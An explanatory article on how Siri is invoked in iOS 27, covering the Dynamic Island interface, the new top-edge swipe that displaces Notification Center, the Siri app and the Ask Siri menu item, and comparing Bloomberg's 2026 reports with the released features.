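# Ask Siri, Write with Siri and the Dynamic Island interface in iOS 27

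## How people reached Siri before, and what Bloomberg reported

Siri is the assistant Apple builds into the iPhone and most of its other devices. People ask it, aloud or in writing, to set a timer, find a photo, send a message or answer a question. Each request starts with an invocation, such as a spoken phrase, a button press, a swipe or a menu choice. For years the iPhone offered only a few ways to invoke Siri. iOS 27, the iPhone operating system Apple released in September 2026, added several more.

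On 24 March 2026, Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the company was testing three new ways to reach Siri: an "Ask Siri" button in the menus of apps, a "Write with Siri" option on the keyboard, and a Siri interface in the Dynamic Island, the pill-shaped area around the front camera on recent iPhones. The Dynamic Island interface would replace the light that then ran around the edges of the screen. Apple (2026) announced versions of all three on 8 June as part of Siri AI, its name for a rebuilt Siri, and released them to the public on 14 September.

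### Voice, button and keyboard

Up to iOS 26, the obvious way to call Siri was to say "Hey Siri" or, if the user allowed it, just "Siri". According to AbilityNet, a British charity that helps disabled and older people use technology, iOS 26 users choose the phrase in Settings and then speak a few set sentences so that Siri can recognise their voice.

People could also activate Siri without a spoken phrase by holding down the side button, or the Home button on iPhones that had one. One switch in Settings turned this method on or off, and another controlled whether Siri worked on a locked phone. Both the button and the spoken phrase still work in iOS 27. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Siri answers silently after a button press if the phone is in Silent mode, but after a spoken phrase it answers out loud unless the user has changed that setting. People with Apple's wired EarPods can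 also activate Siri by holding down the button on the cord.

Typing became a way for everybody to reach Siri only with iOS 18, in 2024. That release brought Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for a set of generative AI features, to the iPhone 15 Pro and iPhone 16 models. With it, users could double-tap the bottom edge of the screen to open a text box and a keyboard. According to Apple's *New features available with iOS 18* (2024), they could type anything they could say, switch between typing and speaking, and pick from suggested requests above the keys. AbilityNet's *How to use Siri by typing your requests in iOS 26* suggests that the steps had hardly changed a year later. The user double-taps the bottom edge, types, taps an upward arrow to send, and taps the box again to ask something else.

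On iPhones without Apple Intelligence, users had to turn on Type to Siri in the accessibility settings before they could type a request. After that, holding the side button opened a text box.

Each of these routes opened an empty prompt, so the user had to describe what the request was about even if it was already on the screen. Apple had meant to fix this in iOS 18. Its feature list for that release includes onscreen awareness, which lets Siri use what is on the display to interpret a request. In the list's example, a friend's text message recommends a coffee shop, the user asks how long it would take to walk "there", and Siri works out where "there" is. The feature did not arrive in iOS 18 and was still missing when Gurman published his March report.

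### The glow, the orb and the Dynamic Island

Siri's on-screen appearance had already changed once, in the same iOS 18 cycle. When 9to5Mac tried the first beta of iOS 18.1, a glowing light around the whole display had replaced the coloured orb that used to float at the bottom of the screen. Pressing the side button set off a strong buzz, and the light spread from the part of the screen next to the button. On the Mac, the new look was more modest and appeared only in the top right corner.

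The light also moved with the sound of the user's voice. Apple's justification for the design was that Siri now took up only the edge of the screen, so the user could keep scrolling, typing or moving around the phone while talking to it. People could also tell from the glow which Siri they had, because a phone that could run Apple Intelligence but had it switched off kept the old orb, as 9to5Mac pointed out in November 2024.

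Apple introduced the Dynamic Island in 2022, before the glow. It expands to show system activity that would otherwise stay out of sight. In iOS 18, for instance, it showed when the phone had a satellite connection and helped the user restore the connection if it dropped. It displayed activity already under way, and users did not start Siri requests from it.

Writing Tools, the Apple Intelligence panel for proofreading, rewriting and summarising, was separate from Siri. Users opened it by selecting text and choosing Writing Tools from the menu that appeared.

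### The report of 24 March

Gurman's article is behind a paywall, so most people read about it in other outlets' summaries. It mainly reported that Apple was rebuilding Siri as a chatbot, code-named Campo, and would present it on 8 June at the Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), Apple's annual event for new software. Users would be able to hold long conversations with it by voice or text, and Apple was testing a separate app, similar in appearance to Messages, to store them. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had earlier resisted pushing people into a chat window. According to iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App and Chatbot Experience in iOS 27* (2026), the popularity of ChatGPT forced the company to adapt.

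Gurman did not name his sources for any of this. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Testing Standalone Siri App and Major AI Overhaul for iOS 27* describes them as familiar with the project and adds that Apple employees were already trying the changes in internal versions of the software. Gizmodo's *Apple Is Testing Features That Will Put Siri All Over Your iPhone Experience* guesses, from how detailed parts of Gurman's article were, that he or someone close to him had a working version. Bloomberg was more explicit about its sources two months later, when it published drawings of the new interface. Its *Apple's iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026) cites information that the agency had viewed and people with knowledge of the plans.

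People would still be able to call Siri in the existing ways. heise's *iOS 27*, a summary from the German technology site, lists the long press of the side button and both wake phrases. The new interface in the Dynamic Island would replace the glowing edges. The Ask Siri button would let people send selected content straight into a new conversation, and iClarified interpreted the keyboard option as a way to make Apple's existing text tools easier to find. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* also reports that Siri would replace Spotlight, the iPhone's built-in search.

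The summaries disagree about how certain these plans were, which matters for judging the forecast's accuracy. For the Dynamic Island, *Apple purportedly plans a standalone Siri app for iOS 27* (Sellers, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's own passage, which begins "One new design in testing". For the menu button and the keyboard option, the outlets mostly paraphrased Bloomberg, each using its own verb.

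| Account | Siri in the Dynamic Island | Ask Siri in menus | Write with Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | "in testing" (Bloomberg's words) | Apple "is working on" it | "reportedly" coming |
| iClarified | Apple "is experimenting with" it | "being tested" | "appearing at the top of the keyboard" |
| MacRumors | Apple "is testing" it | "possible" | the keyboard "could get" it |
| Gizmodo | "one possible design" | apps "may" have it | "possible" |
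| heise | Apple "plans" it | Apple is "considering" it | no mention |
| iPhone in Canada | no mention | in testing, "may appear" | Apple "is also working on" it |

On the Dynamic Island, heise's "plans" is firmer than Bloomberg's text, which describes "one new design" in testing. Apple might still have dropped that design, and "one" leaves room for others. Two outlets say Apple was testing Ask Siri, while heise says the company was only considering it and MacRumors calls it possible. All of these can be true if Apple had built the button but not yet decided to ship it, which is probably the best reading. The summaries describe Write with Siri as work in progress. The June presentation was a firm plan in the summaries, but none of the three controls was.

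AppleInsider dropped most of the hedging and wrote that Siri in iOS 27 "will include" both the app and the Ask Siri button. That turned out to be correct, but the evidence available in March didn't justify the confidence.

Two outlets also misunderstood what Ask Siri was. Engadget's *Apple could give Siri a standalone app and an 'Ask Siri' button* described the feature as a way to make requests in ordinary conversational language, and Stuff's *iOS 27 will include a standalone Siri app* called it a voice mode. Gizmodo quoted Gurman describing a menu option that sends "selected content into a new Siri conversation". The feature works this way in the released version of iOS 27, where the user touches and holds an item such as a file or photo and picks Ask Siri from the menu that appears.

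### The app that was not going to exist

The March report contradicted one that Gurman had published on 21 January, which said Apple would build the chatbot, then code-named Campos, into its operating systems. People would summon it by voice or with the side button, "the same way they open Siri now", according to Bloomberg's *Apple to Revamp Siri as Built-In Chatbot to Fend Off OpenAI* (2026). Apple had a standalone app internally but "doesn't plan to offer that version to customers", as quoted in iDrop News' *Apple's AI Pivot*. MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026) reported the same. The previous September, Bloomberg's *Apple Builds a ChatGPT-Like App to Help Test the Revamped Siri* (2025) had already revealed an internal test app code-named Veritas.

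Nine weeks after the January report, the app was apparently a candidate for release. MacRumors concluded that plans had changed, but one of its readers thought it more likely that Gurman had been wrong.

Federighi's later remarks support MacRumors. He told journalists after the June keynote that Apple "did go back and forth" over how people should return to an old conversation before it settled on an app, Tom's Guide reported. This shows that the question was open inside Apple at some point, and a reporter with good sources would then have heard different answers in different months. Federighi gave no dates, so his remarks don't prove that the January report was accurate when it appeared.

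### How people took it

The reception in March was rather sour, mostly because of Apple's record. The company had advertised a more capable Siri with the iPhone 16 in 2024 and then failed to deliver it. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported that problems in testing were pushing features from iOS 26.4, due in March, to later versions, possibly as late as iOS 27. Engadget said it was hard to know how much of the overhaul would be ready in the first release, and that the only thing Apple had really confirmed so far was its use of Google's Gemini models.

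iPhone in Canada ended its summary with the opinion that there was no point in even turning Apple Intelligence on. Under the MacRumors article, the top-rated comment asked whether Gurman was himself a chatbot, and hoped that the new Siri icon would not be a paper clip. Another reader refused to give the matter any thought until ordinary people had the software in their hands. In May Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over the delayed features.

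Given that history, it was reasonable to doubt the timetable, but less so to doubt the three controls, which were small pieces of interface that Apple already had in some working form.

### From March to September

Later reports were more detailed and much less tentative. By mid-May, they described the Dynamic Island as the main place users would find Siri, rather than as one option in testing.

- 26 March: Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported that Apple would let competitors of ChatGPT connect to Siri as well.
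- 19 April: Gurman wrote in his newsletter that Apple's artwork for WWDC gave a glimpse of the new design. MacRumors' *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature* (2026) passes on the details, among them a "Search or Ask" prompt and a "thin glow" around the Dynamic Island.
- 12 May: A longer Bloomberg report added a swipe down from the top centre of the screen, which would work in any app. It also treated the Siri app as settled, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App* (2026).
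- 18 and 28 May: Two more reports followed. The later one carried Bloomberg's drawings, and Android Authority took from it that Apple would abandon the glowing edges.
- 8 June: Apple announced Siri AI at WWDC and opened it to developers for testing the same day.
- 22 June: Apple issued the second beta of iOS 27.
- 14 September: iOS 27 came out. Apple (2026) began offering Siri AI as a beta in English, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to follow in October.

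In Gurman's April description, Apple kept Siri's glow but shrank it to a thin light and moved it from the edge of the screen to the edge of the Dynamic Island.

### What Siri AI is

Siri AI is a new version of Siri that can hold a conversation, search the user's messages, emails and photos, use what is on the screen, look things up on the web and carry out actions inside apps. It runs on models that Apple developed with Google. Federighi described this in the keynote as "leveraging the technologies behind their Gemini family of models", in a passage transcribed by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB). Siri AI is still in beta, and users can go back to the previous version, which Apple now calls Siri Classic.

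The new assistant is not Google's Gemini under an Apple name. "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers," Federighi told the press on 8 June, a remark that leads into the privacy argument in Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Siri AI also does not use the Gemini app's code or Google Search. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* has the fullest record of the press session, including an account by Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, of what Google contributed. Apple trained most of the new models on proprietary data and refined them with the output of Google's best Gemini models. The most capable one, for complex reasoning and multi-step tasks, comes close to those Gemini models in quality.

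The session also explained what happens after a user invokes Siri by any route. A component called the System Orchestrator receives the request and gathers what it needs: an index of the user's personal content, the actions that installed apps offer, and, where relevant, the content of the screen. Models on the phone handle simple requests. The orchestrator sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed to process requests without storing them or letting anyone, including Apple, see them.

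Mike Rockwell, who leads the Siri team, said that Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" for the iOS 27 overhaul (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). In March, heise was still unsure whether the Gemini-based technology would run in Apple's data centres or in Google's cloud. Part of it does run in Google's cloud, where Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia processors for the largest model.

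## Siri in the Dynamic Island

In iOS 27, Siri appears in the Dynamic Island at the top of the iPhone's screen. When someone activates Siri, a coloured shape grows out of the island, and the answer opens in the same place. The user can then pull the answer down to ask something else.

### One request from start to finish

To ask Siri a question, a user can say "Siri, what's the weather this afternoon?" or hold the side button and ask. They can also swipe down from the top of the screen to open Search or Ask, a text field that takes both searches and questions to Siri. Apple lists all three methods in its user guide for the released software. Jain points out in *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island* that the side button goes straight to Siri, while the field opened by the swipe also serves as Spotlight.

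When the user speaks or holds the button, a glowing shape comes out of the island. MacRumors' *Siri Uses Pill Shape to Hide the Dynamic Island in iOS 27* (2026) describes it as a swirling, pill-shaped orb that hides the display cutouts, as other Dynamic Island animations do. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* calls it a "glassy" bubble with bright colours.

After swiping, users can speak or type their question. *Start Typing to Siri Right from Your Home Screen* (Intriago, 2026) demonstrates typing on an iPhone 15 Pro. Intriago swiped down from the middle of the Home Screen to open the search field, typed a request, and tapped either a blue arrow on the keyboard or a line marked "Show Results".

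An animation plays while Siri works on the question. The bubble then expands to show a short answer, which for some requests includes a card with information from an app. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, asking about the weather brings up the current forecast, and asking about upcoming events brings up a list formatted like the Calendar app.

Suppose the user also wants to know whether it will be dry by six. They swipe down on the grey bar at the bottom of the Siri window. The window grows to show a more detailed answer and a text box for the next question. The user can type in the box, tap a microphone icon to speak, or use the "+" button to add an image or a document. The follow-up belongs to the same conversation, so the user shouldn't have to mention the weather again.

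Tapping the pair of outward-facing arrows in the upper right corner of the window opens the conversation in the Siri app. Until then, the web page stays open underneath.

Most of these visual details come from people who tried test versions of iOS 27 in June and July. Apple's user guide confirms the ways to start a request in the released version, but its page on activating Siri doesn't describe the animation or the answer window. Small things, such as the "Show Results" label, may have changed by September.

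### Where the conversation is kept

A MacRumors reader complained about the old Siri in May: "I hate asking Siri something, only for the result to disappear." The reader added that there was no history, and had wanted a dedicated Siri app since the first week.

iOS 27 has one. The app comes with the update, and Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds an all-new app to your iPhone’s Home Screen*, notes that Apple had never before preinstalled Siri as an app of its own. People can start new conversations in it or pick up old ones. iCloud, Apple's online storage service, copies the history to the user's other devices, so a conversation that began on a Mac can continue on an iPhone.

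Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* describes the app's controls. A toggle in the upper right corner switches between a list of conversations and a grid of cards. Users can pin, rename or delete a conversation by pressing and holding it. Under Keep Conversations in the Siri settings, they can choose to store the history for 30 days, a year or forever.

Sources differ on which requests the Siri app saves. iPhone Life's *Siri App* describes a record of "any request or conversation", but Engadget found that the app leaves out some short commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Engadget's version is more specific and probably right. The weather conversation above should be in the app either way, because the arrows in its window open it there.

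Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October. MacRumors reported that the update let Siri AI recall earlier conversations, so a user could ask about a restaurant it had recommended before.

### The reported designs and the released one

Bloomberg described this interface in increasing detail between March and the end of May. In the March version, as MacRumors summarised it, a glowing Siri icon and a "searching" label appeared in the Dynamic Island while Siri worked. The island then expanded into a larger translucent panel with the results, and pulling down on the panel started a conversation.

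Gurman's April description included a glowing cursor as well as the "Search or Ask" prompt and thin glow. MacRumors also places the glow in the search bar of the Siri app. By 12 May, the icon had become a pill-shaped animation. Two weeks later, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Redesign Will Use Dark Color Scheme* (2026) reported that the version in testing was entirely dark, with no light mode "for now", and that the cursor blinked in softer versions of the old glow's pink, blue, purple and orange.

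Bloomberg's drawings followed on 28 May. Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like* quotes Gurman's warning that Apple "often tests multiple designs of features internally" and that the final version could differ.

One drawing showed the Search or Ask screen with a row of familiar Siri Suggestions, eight apps the phone predicts the user will want. Results appeared on a card that "pops out of the Dynamic Island". The Siri app had a dark background and an "Ask Siri" field at the bottom, with a microphone icon for voice and a paperclip for attachments, according to MacRumors. BGR's *This Is What Apple's Upgraded iOS 27 Siri Might Actually Look Like* noted that the drawings kept Liquid Glass, the design style Apple introduced with iOS 26.

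| Reported detail | What users found in iOS 27 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Glowing icon, later a pill-shaped animation | A glowing, swirling pill | Held |
| "Searching" label | An animation, with no mention of a label | Unclear |
| "Search or Ask" prompt | A field of that name | Held |
| Thin glow around the island | A whole glowing pill | Apparently changed |
| Translucent panel or card with results | A glassy bubble that expands into an answer | Held in outline |
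| Cards for weather and appointments | Cards for both | Held |
| Pulling down starts a conversation | Pulling down opens a text box | Held |
| Pulling down leads into the Siri app | A separate button opens the app | Changed |
| Paperclip for attachments | "+" button | Changed |
| History that can expire | 30 days, one year or forever | Held |
| Dark colours only, with a coloured cursor | No mention of either | Unclear |
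| Eight suggested apps | No mention of a number | Unclear |

Bloomberg's March description was largely accurate, although Bloomberg had presented it as one design in testing. Apple released the same basic sequence, in which a glowing sign appears, a panel shows results and the user pulls for more.

Apple may have dropped the "searching" label late. Bloomberg's reporting included it in March and again on 26 May, so it was probably in the test software for at least two months. MacRumors (2026) left it out of a 2 June summary of the expected design, which described only a glowing pill to show that Siri was processing a request. The hands-on accounts don't mention a label either, but reviewers could easily have omitted such a small detail.

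Gurman wrote on 28 May that swiping down further would open a chat "inside the Siri app", but on Intriago's phone the swipe only made the window larger, and opening the app took another tap. Users can therefore ask several questions in a row without leaving what they were doing. The earlier reports, which said only that the swipe led to a "conversation mode", were more accurate.

The paperclip is weaker evidence of a change. Apple may have replaced it with a plus sign after Bloomberg's sources saw the software, or Bloomberg's illustrators may have drawn the wrong icon.

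### What changes without the edge glow

Apple gave a reason for adding the edge glow in 2024 but has said less about removing it. In its June announcement, Apple described how to start Siri from the Dynamic Island but gave no reason for moving it there. The explanations below are therefore inferences, some of them by journalists and readers.

Apple now uses a round orb for Siri in most places, including the Siri app's icon. On the iPhone the orb becomes a pill, which MacRumors attributes to the hardware, since the shape has to cover the wide Dynamic Island. 9to5Mac's *Siri AI hints at new iPhone 18 Pro design change* gives the same explanation and adds that a Siri narrower than the island would probably look strange.

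That explains the pill but not why Apple dropped the glow. A reader who commented under the 9to5Mac article suggested a better explanation for that. An orb works on every Apple device, while a light around the screen needs edges the user can see, which the Vision Pro headset lacks. The same reader thought Apple put Siri in the island because swiping down from it makes a good gesture. Both suggestions fit what Apple released, though neither comes from Apple.

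Siri's old glow surrounded the whole display, so users could notice it wherever they looked on the screen. The new pill is at the top, where the answer will also appear, so users don't have to search for the answer. However, someone looking at the keyboard could miss the pill more easily than the old glow, which ran right past the keyboard.

The app underneath stays mostly visible while Siri listens, as it did with the glow, because the pill is only slightly larger than the island. Siri's answers cover more, with a forecast hiding part of the page and a long conversation hiding much of it. Apple emphasised in 2024 that users could keep reading while they used Siri, but here they can do so only until they pull the window down.

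It is less clear how well the pill shows that Siri is listening. The edge glow moved with the user's voice, so people could see that the phone was hearing them. MacRumors describes a bubble when Siri starts and an animation while it processes a request, but doesn't mention any reaction to the voice. If the two animations look alike, a user may not know whether to keep talking or wait, which a "searching" label would have made clear.

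Some people liked the old look better. In the top-rated comment under the MacRumors article on the pill, a reader preferred "the rainbow edge glow" and found the floating bubble less friendly. The comment had 15 votes, too few to show how most users feel.

### iPhones without a Dynamic Island

Another MacRumors reader asked in May, "My 16e doesn't have an island. Where will Siri live?!" The iPhone 16e and 17e can run Siri AI, but they have a notch, a fixed black area at the top of the display, where other recent models have the island.

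Jain found that the swipe for Search or Ask didn't work on either phone in the first developer beta. Owners can still start Siri with spoken phrases or the side button, which don't depend on the Dynamic Island. Neither Jain nor Apple's page on activating Siri describes what Siri looks like on these phones once it starts.

Jain thought Apple might extend the swipe to more phones before the release. There seems to be no technical obstacle, because the swipe works on iPads, which have no Dynamic Island, according to the Apple news site Cult of Mac. But Apple still calls this method "Use the Dynamic Island on iPhone" in the user guide, so the swipe may not come to phones without one, such as the iPhone 16e.

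The basic iPhone 15 has a Dynamic Island but doesn't get the new interface because it can't run Siri AI.

### The iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone Duo

In June, Apple watchers suggested that the pill shape might be temporary. According to rumours, the iPhone 18 Pro's island would be about 13.5 mm wide instead of 20.7 mm, and a user on X suggested that this would give Siri room to become a proper circle. MacRumors reported this as a possibility, while 9to5Mac was more confident and said that a new iPhone in the autumn would show Siri "as it was intended".

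Apple (2026) announced the smaller island with the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September and said that it could show three Live Activities (running updates from apps) at once. The announcement doesn't give measurements or describe Siri's shape, so the circle remains a guess. The 9to5Mac reader with the theory about the Vision Pro objected to the prediction at the time, saying that a smaller island would allow a round Siri but didn't mean Apple was planning one.

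The iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, went on sale on 23 October with a 5.4-inch outer display and a 7.6-inch inner one. Apple (2026) turned the Dynamic Island upright and put it at the side of both displays, where it expands to show Live Activities and alerts. Apple doesn't explain in the announcement how Siri's pill fits into the upright island or which way an answer opens from it.

The inner display has no visible hole for the camera either. MacRumors (2026) found that the camera sits under the screen, invisible against light colours and faintly visible against dark ones. Yet Apple's *iPhone Duo Technical Specifications* list a Dynamic Island for both displays. The inner display has no cutout to disguise, so Apple presumably included the island there because people expect it to show system activity.

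When the Duo is open, users can have a conversation with Siri AI on one side of the screen without covering the content on the other. Someone planning a walk could ask about the weather while keeping a map in full view, which isn't possible on an ordinary iPhone once the conversation window is open.

### iPad and Mac

On the iPad and Mac, Siri first appears as a round orb. Apple has built Siri AI into Spotlight on both, so people can type questions in the same place they type searches. The Siri app is also available on both and includes conversations they started on the iPhone.

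## The swipe from the top of the screen: search and notifications

iPhone users already had a use for the swipe that now opens Search or Ask. Since 2011 it had opened Notification Center, the list of recent alerts from their apps. Once someone turns on Siri AI, swiping down from the centre of the top edge opens Search or Ask instead, and they have to start from the top left corner to see their notifications.

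### The top edge, zone by zone

Funaki (2026) tested the gesture on an iPhone 17 with iOS 27.2 for *iOS27.2で上からスワイプするとSiri AIが出る、通知センターを開く方法*, a Japanese guide to the change. The top edge has three zones, and only the middle one works differently.

| Where the swipe down starts | Before, or with Siri AI off | With Siri AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Left corner | Notification Center | Notification Center |
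| Centre | Notification Center | Search or Ask |
| Right corner | Control Center (quick settings) | Control Center |

As Smith (2026) points out in *If Your iPhone's Notification Swipe Stopped Working, Here's Why*, people who always swiped from the left corner can therefore carry on as before. Notifications also now slide in from the left instead of dropping from the top, which hints at where to swipe.

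Apple's user guide is less exact than the table. Its instruction for activating Siri is "Swipe down from the top of the screen", without mentioning the centre. Swiping down from the left corner opens notifications instead.

Apple adjusted the zones during testing. In the first beta, Siri's zone took up nearly the whole top edge and left little room for Notification Center, especially if the user had hidden the date or the AM/PM display. The second beta gave the two corners roughly equal space, with Siri between them, according to Cult of Mac's *iOS 27 just broke your oldest iPhone habit*.

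PhoneArena describes each corner zone as about two app columns wide. That can't be right for an iPhone, because its Home Screen is normally four columns wide and the two zones would leave no space for Siri. The measurement probably comes from an iPad, the device shown in the article's picture.

### Only with Siri AI on

Some early accounts suggested that iOS 27 would move Notification Center for everybody. Gurman reported the move on 5 June, three days before Apple's announcement. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026) described it as a general change in iOS 27, but added that it might apply only to the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models.

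*iOS 27 just broke 15 years of muscle memory* (Hall, 2026), published by 9to5Mac on 10 June and based on the first beta, reported that the centre swipe changed only when the user enabled Siri AI, on both the iPhone and the iPad. By default, the swipe still opened Notification Center.

The released software works the same way. Hall (2026) confirmed this in October in *iOS 27 breaks 15 years of muscle memory on iPhone and iPad*, and Apple's user guide lists the swipe only for people who have Siri AI. The best evidence is Funaki's test, in which switching back to Siri Classic also restored the old swipe. The phone and the version of iOS stayed the same, so the change of assistant must have changed the swipe.

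People using Siri AI in English had had the gesture since September, but in Japan it looked new in iOS 27.2 because Siri AI became available in Japanese with that update in late October. Funaki reports that people who installed it complained that Notification Center was hard to open and that Siri kept starting.

Turning on Siri AI may not be enough on the iPhone 16e and 17e, where the new swipe didn't work in the first beta.

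### No separate switch

Users who want the old swipe back have to give up Siri AI altogether. Funaki found no way to customise the gestures along the top edge in iOS 27.2, and it is very unlikely that iOS 27.1 had one, since Apple would have had to remove it within weeks.

Nothing had changed by 25 November, according to *用户15年的操作习惯被苹果强行改变* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. It cites a technology writer who still wasn't used to the gesture after several months and would turn it off without hesitation if Apple offered a switch.

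The next update, iOS 27.3, was in testing that month. *iOS 27.3 beta 1* (Pandey, 2026) highlights a redesigned Health app, more control for Siri across apps, and vertical tabs in Safari. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) highlights Siri's access to health data and whole web pages, new ways to lock the iPhone Duo, and daily limits on AI use. Neither highlights a setting for the swipe. Apple could still add one, but there was no sign of it by early December, when Smith was still directing people to the top left corner.

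Users who find the corner awkward can open Notification Center in two other ways without giving up Siri AI. Funaki suggests a pair of accessibility features, both in Settings under Accessibility and then Touch:

- **Back Tap:** the user assigns Notification Center to a double tap on the back of the phone.
- **AssistiveTouch:** a round button stays on the screen, and the user sets a single tap on it to open Notification Center.

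Funaki recommends Back Tap for people who don't want an extra button on the display.

### What happened to Spotlight

Until iOS 27, people opened Spotlight by swiping down on the Home Screen or tapping the Search field at the bottom, and they couldn't open it from inside an app. Jain contrasts this with the Mac, where pressing Command-Space opens Spotlight over whatever is on the screen. The new swipe gives the iPhone a similar shortcut.

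The old swipe down from the middle of the Home Screen still works. Apple's *Use Spotlight Search on your iPhone, iPad or iPod touch* lists this swipe for search and says that in iOS 27 users can also reach Siri AI this way on devices that support it. Owners of an iPhone 16e should therefore be able to type to Siri from the Home Screen, even if they can't from inside an app.

Search or Ask handles ordinary searches much as Spotlight did. Results appear as the user types, and tapping one opens it, so opening an app doesn't require a conversation with Siri. Jain used the field to find other apps while watching YouTube, to look up files on the phone, and to do a sum while checking a bank balance, which previously meant switching to the calculator and back.

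Digital Trends' *3 siri ai features that have genuinely improved my day to day* reports that Siri AI also lets the search find photos, a particular text message or an email. It praises the email search most, because Apple's Mail app had been so bad at it. For web questions, it says the new search usually gives a short answer on the spot, whereas Spotlight used to open Safari with a list of links.

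People can also ask about whatever is on the screen. While a song was playing, Jain asked when it had come out, without naming it, and Siri gave the release date. During a Spider-Man trailer, Siri identified the actors. With a Gmail inbox open, it picked out the emails from Jain's employer. These are one reviewer's successes in the first week of testing, so they don't show how often Siri gets such requests right.

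In March, MacRumors reported that Siri would replace Spotlight. The report was right about what users see, and MacRumors still says that the new interface "replaces the former Spotlight search option" on the iPhone, but the old search functions remain. Jain calls the result "Spotlight with Siri", which is probably the best description. Apple still uses the Spotlight name in its support pages.

Bloomberg's May report was closer to the released version. It described a search similar to Spotlight that could show "more advanced results and additional data from within apps", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27’s ‘completely rebuilt’ Siri will include a new system-wide search gesture*. In MacRumors' *Siri in iOS 27*, a guide written before the announcement, the field was expected to open apps, start text messages, add calendar appointments, run shortcuts in apps and search the web. Neither the March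 summaries nor 9to5Mac's account of the May report mentions that the new swipe would replace the one for notifications. Gurman first reported this on 5 June.

### Asking ChatGPT instead

Siri answers by default, but users can send a question to ChatGPT from the Siri app. In the June beta, they pressed and held the app's text field, tapped "Ask…", and chose Siri or ChatGPT from a small menu (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*).

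In May, Gurman predicted that users would be able to press the Search or Ask bar and switch to "third-party offerings like ChatGPT or Gemini", according to 9to5Mac. The June beta had a similar menu, but Mendes found it in the Siri app, and it didn't include Gemini. It isn't clear whether pressing the Search or Ask bar opens the same menu in the released version.

If it doesn't, someone reading a web page has to open the Siri app before asking ChatGPT about the page. That takes longer than the single press Gurman described, and a person who mainly uses ChatGPT might as well open the ChatGPT app.

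Apple may add other services later. In its guide, MacRumors expected users to choose them under "Extensions" in Settings and find compatible chatbots in a section of the App Store.

### A habit since 2011

The main objection to the new gesture is that it breaks a 15-year-old habit. Cult of Mac predicted that users would swipe in the wrong place for the first few weeks, but Hall, who had used the test versions all summer, was "still adjusting" in October.

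The new position is also harder for some people to reach. The top left corner is far from the thumb of someone holding the phone in their right hand, particularly on a large model such as a Pro Max, and 凤凰网 notes that they may have to change their grip to check their notifications.

In June, PhoneArena asked its readers about the change. Eight of the 13 who voted wanted their old swipe back and four were willing to adapt, but 13 people are too few to tell us much about iPhone users in general. The site also points out that Android phones avoid the problem, because pulling down from the top still opens notifications and Google's Gemini assistant has its own trigger.

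Several writers expect people to get used to the gesture, as they did with the changes on the iPhone X in 2017. That phone had no Home button, and its Control Center opened from the top right corner instead of the bottom edge. Blake (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri AI gesture could be the biggest change*, cites the iPhone X as a reason to expect a quick adjustment. According to PhoneArena, getting used to the iPhone X took a few months.

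The comparison is fair as far as learning goes, but Apple had a stronger reason to change its gestures in 2017. Without a Home button, people needed a new way to leave an app, and swiping up from the bottom was an obvious candidate. In iOS 27, they could already call Siri with their voice or the side button. According to Smith, Apple hasn't explained why it also needed the centre of the top edge. Smith suspects that pressure from rival assistants played a part.

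People who like the gesture have a better argument, which is that it brings search into every app and the side button doesn't. Jain had left the iPhone for Android because they disliked iOS 26. After a week with the test version, they called the swipe one of the features they used most and even considered returning to the iPhone because of it.

Jain's experience is a good reason to have a search gesture that works everywhere, but it doesn't show which part of the top edge should open search. Most people probably check their notifications more often than they search from inside an app, so giving search the easier spot will inconvenience some of them more than it helps. Apple could add a switch that swaps the two gestures.

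## The Ask Siri item in menus

The Ask Siri item lets a user select what a question is about before asking it. It appears in context menus, the lists of actions that open when someone touches and holds an item on an iPhone or Control-clicks it on a Mac. For example, a user can touch and hold one photo in an album, choose Ask Siri and type a question about it. Search or Ask opens with an empty field, so the user has to explain what the question is about or rely on Siri to work it out from the screen.

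### The reported button and the released one

Bloomberg's article of 24 March, available in full as ThePrint's *Apple plans AI reboot With Siri app, new look* (2026), described an "Ask Siri" toggle in menus across Apple's built-in apps. A user could, for example, ask for more information about highlighted text or bring up related emails. Bloomberg added that the ChatGPT app for iPhone already had something similar.

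The full text also helps explain why the summaries differed on how firm the plan was. Bloomberg wrote that Apple was "testing the idea" of new ways to access Siri and, in the next sentence, that the toggle "will appear" in menus. A journalist could therefore cite the article to call the button possible or, as AppleInsider did, certain.

The released item works much as Bloomberg described. According to Apple, choosing Ask Siri for text, an image or a document on an iPhone opens the Search or Ask field, where the user can type a request. The rest of the exchange therefore takes place in the Dynamic Island interface. The item is available only to people who have turned on Siri AI.

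Ask Siri also appears outside Apple's own apps, which is the main difference from Bloomberg's report. Apple told developers in June that people would be able to start a conversation with Siri from third-party apps. Bloomberg's sources may have seen test software in which only the built-in apps had the button, or Apple may have expanded the plan after March.

### Text, pictures and files

Someone who doesn't understand a paragraph in a long article can select it and ask Siri to explain it. Siri then works with only that paragraph instead of the whole screen. Apple offers Write with Siri on the keyboard for changing text.

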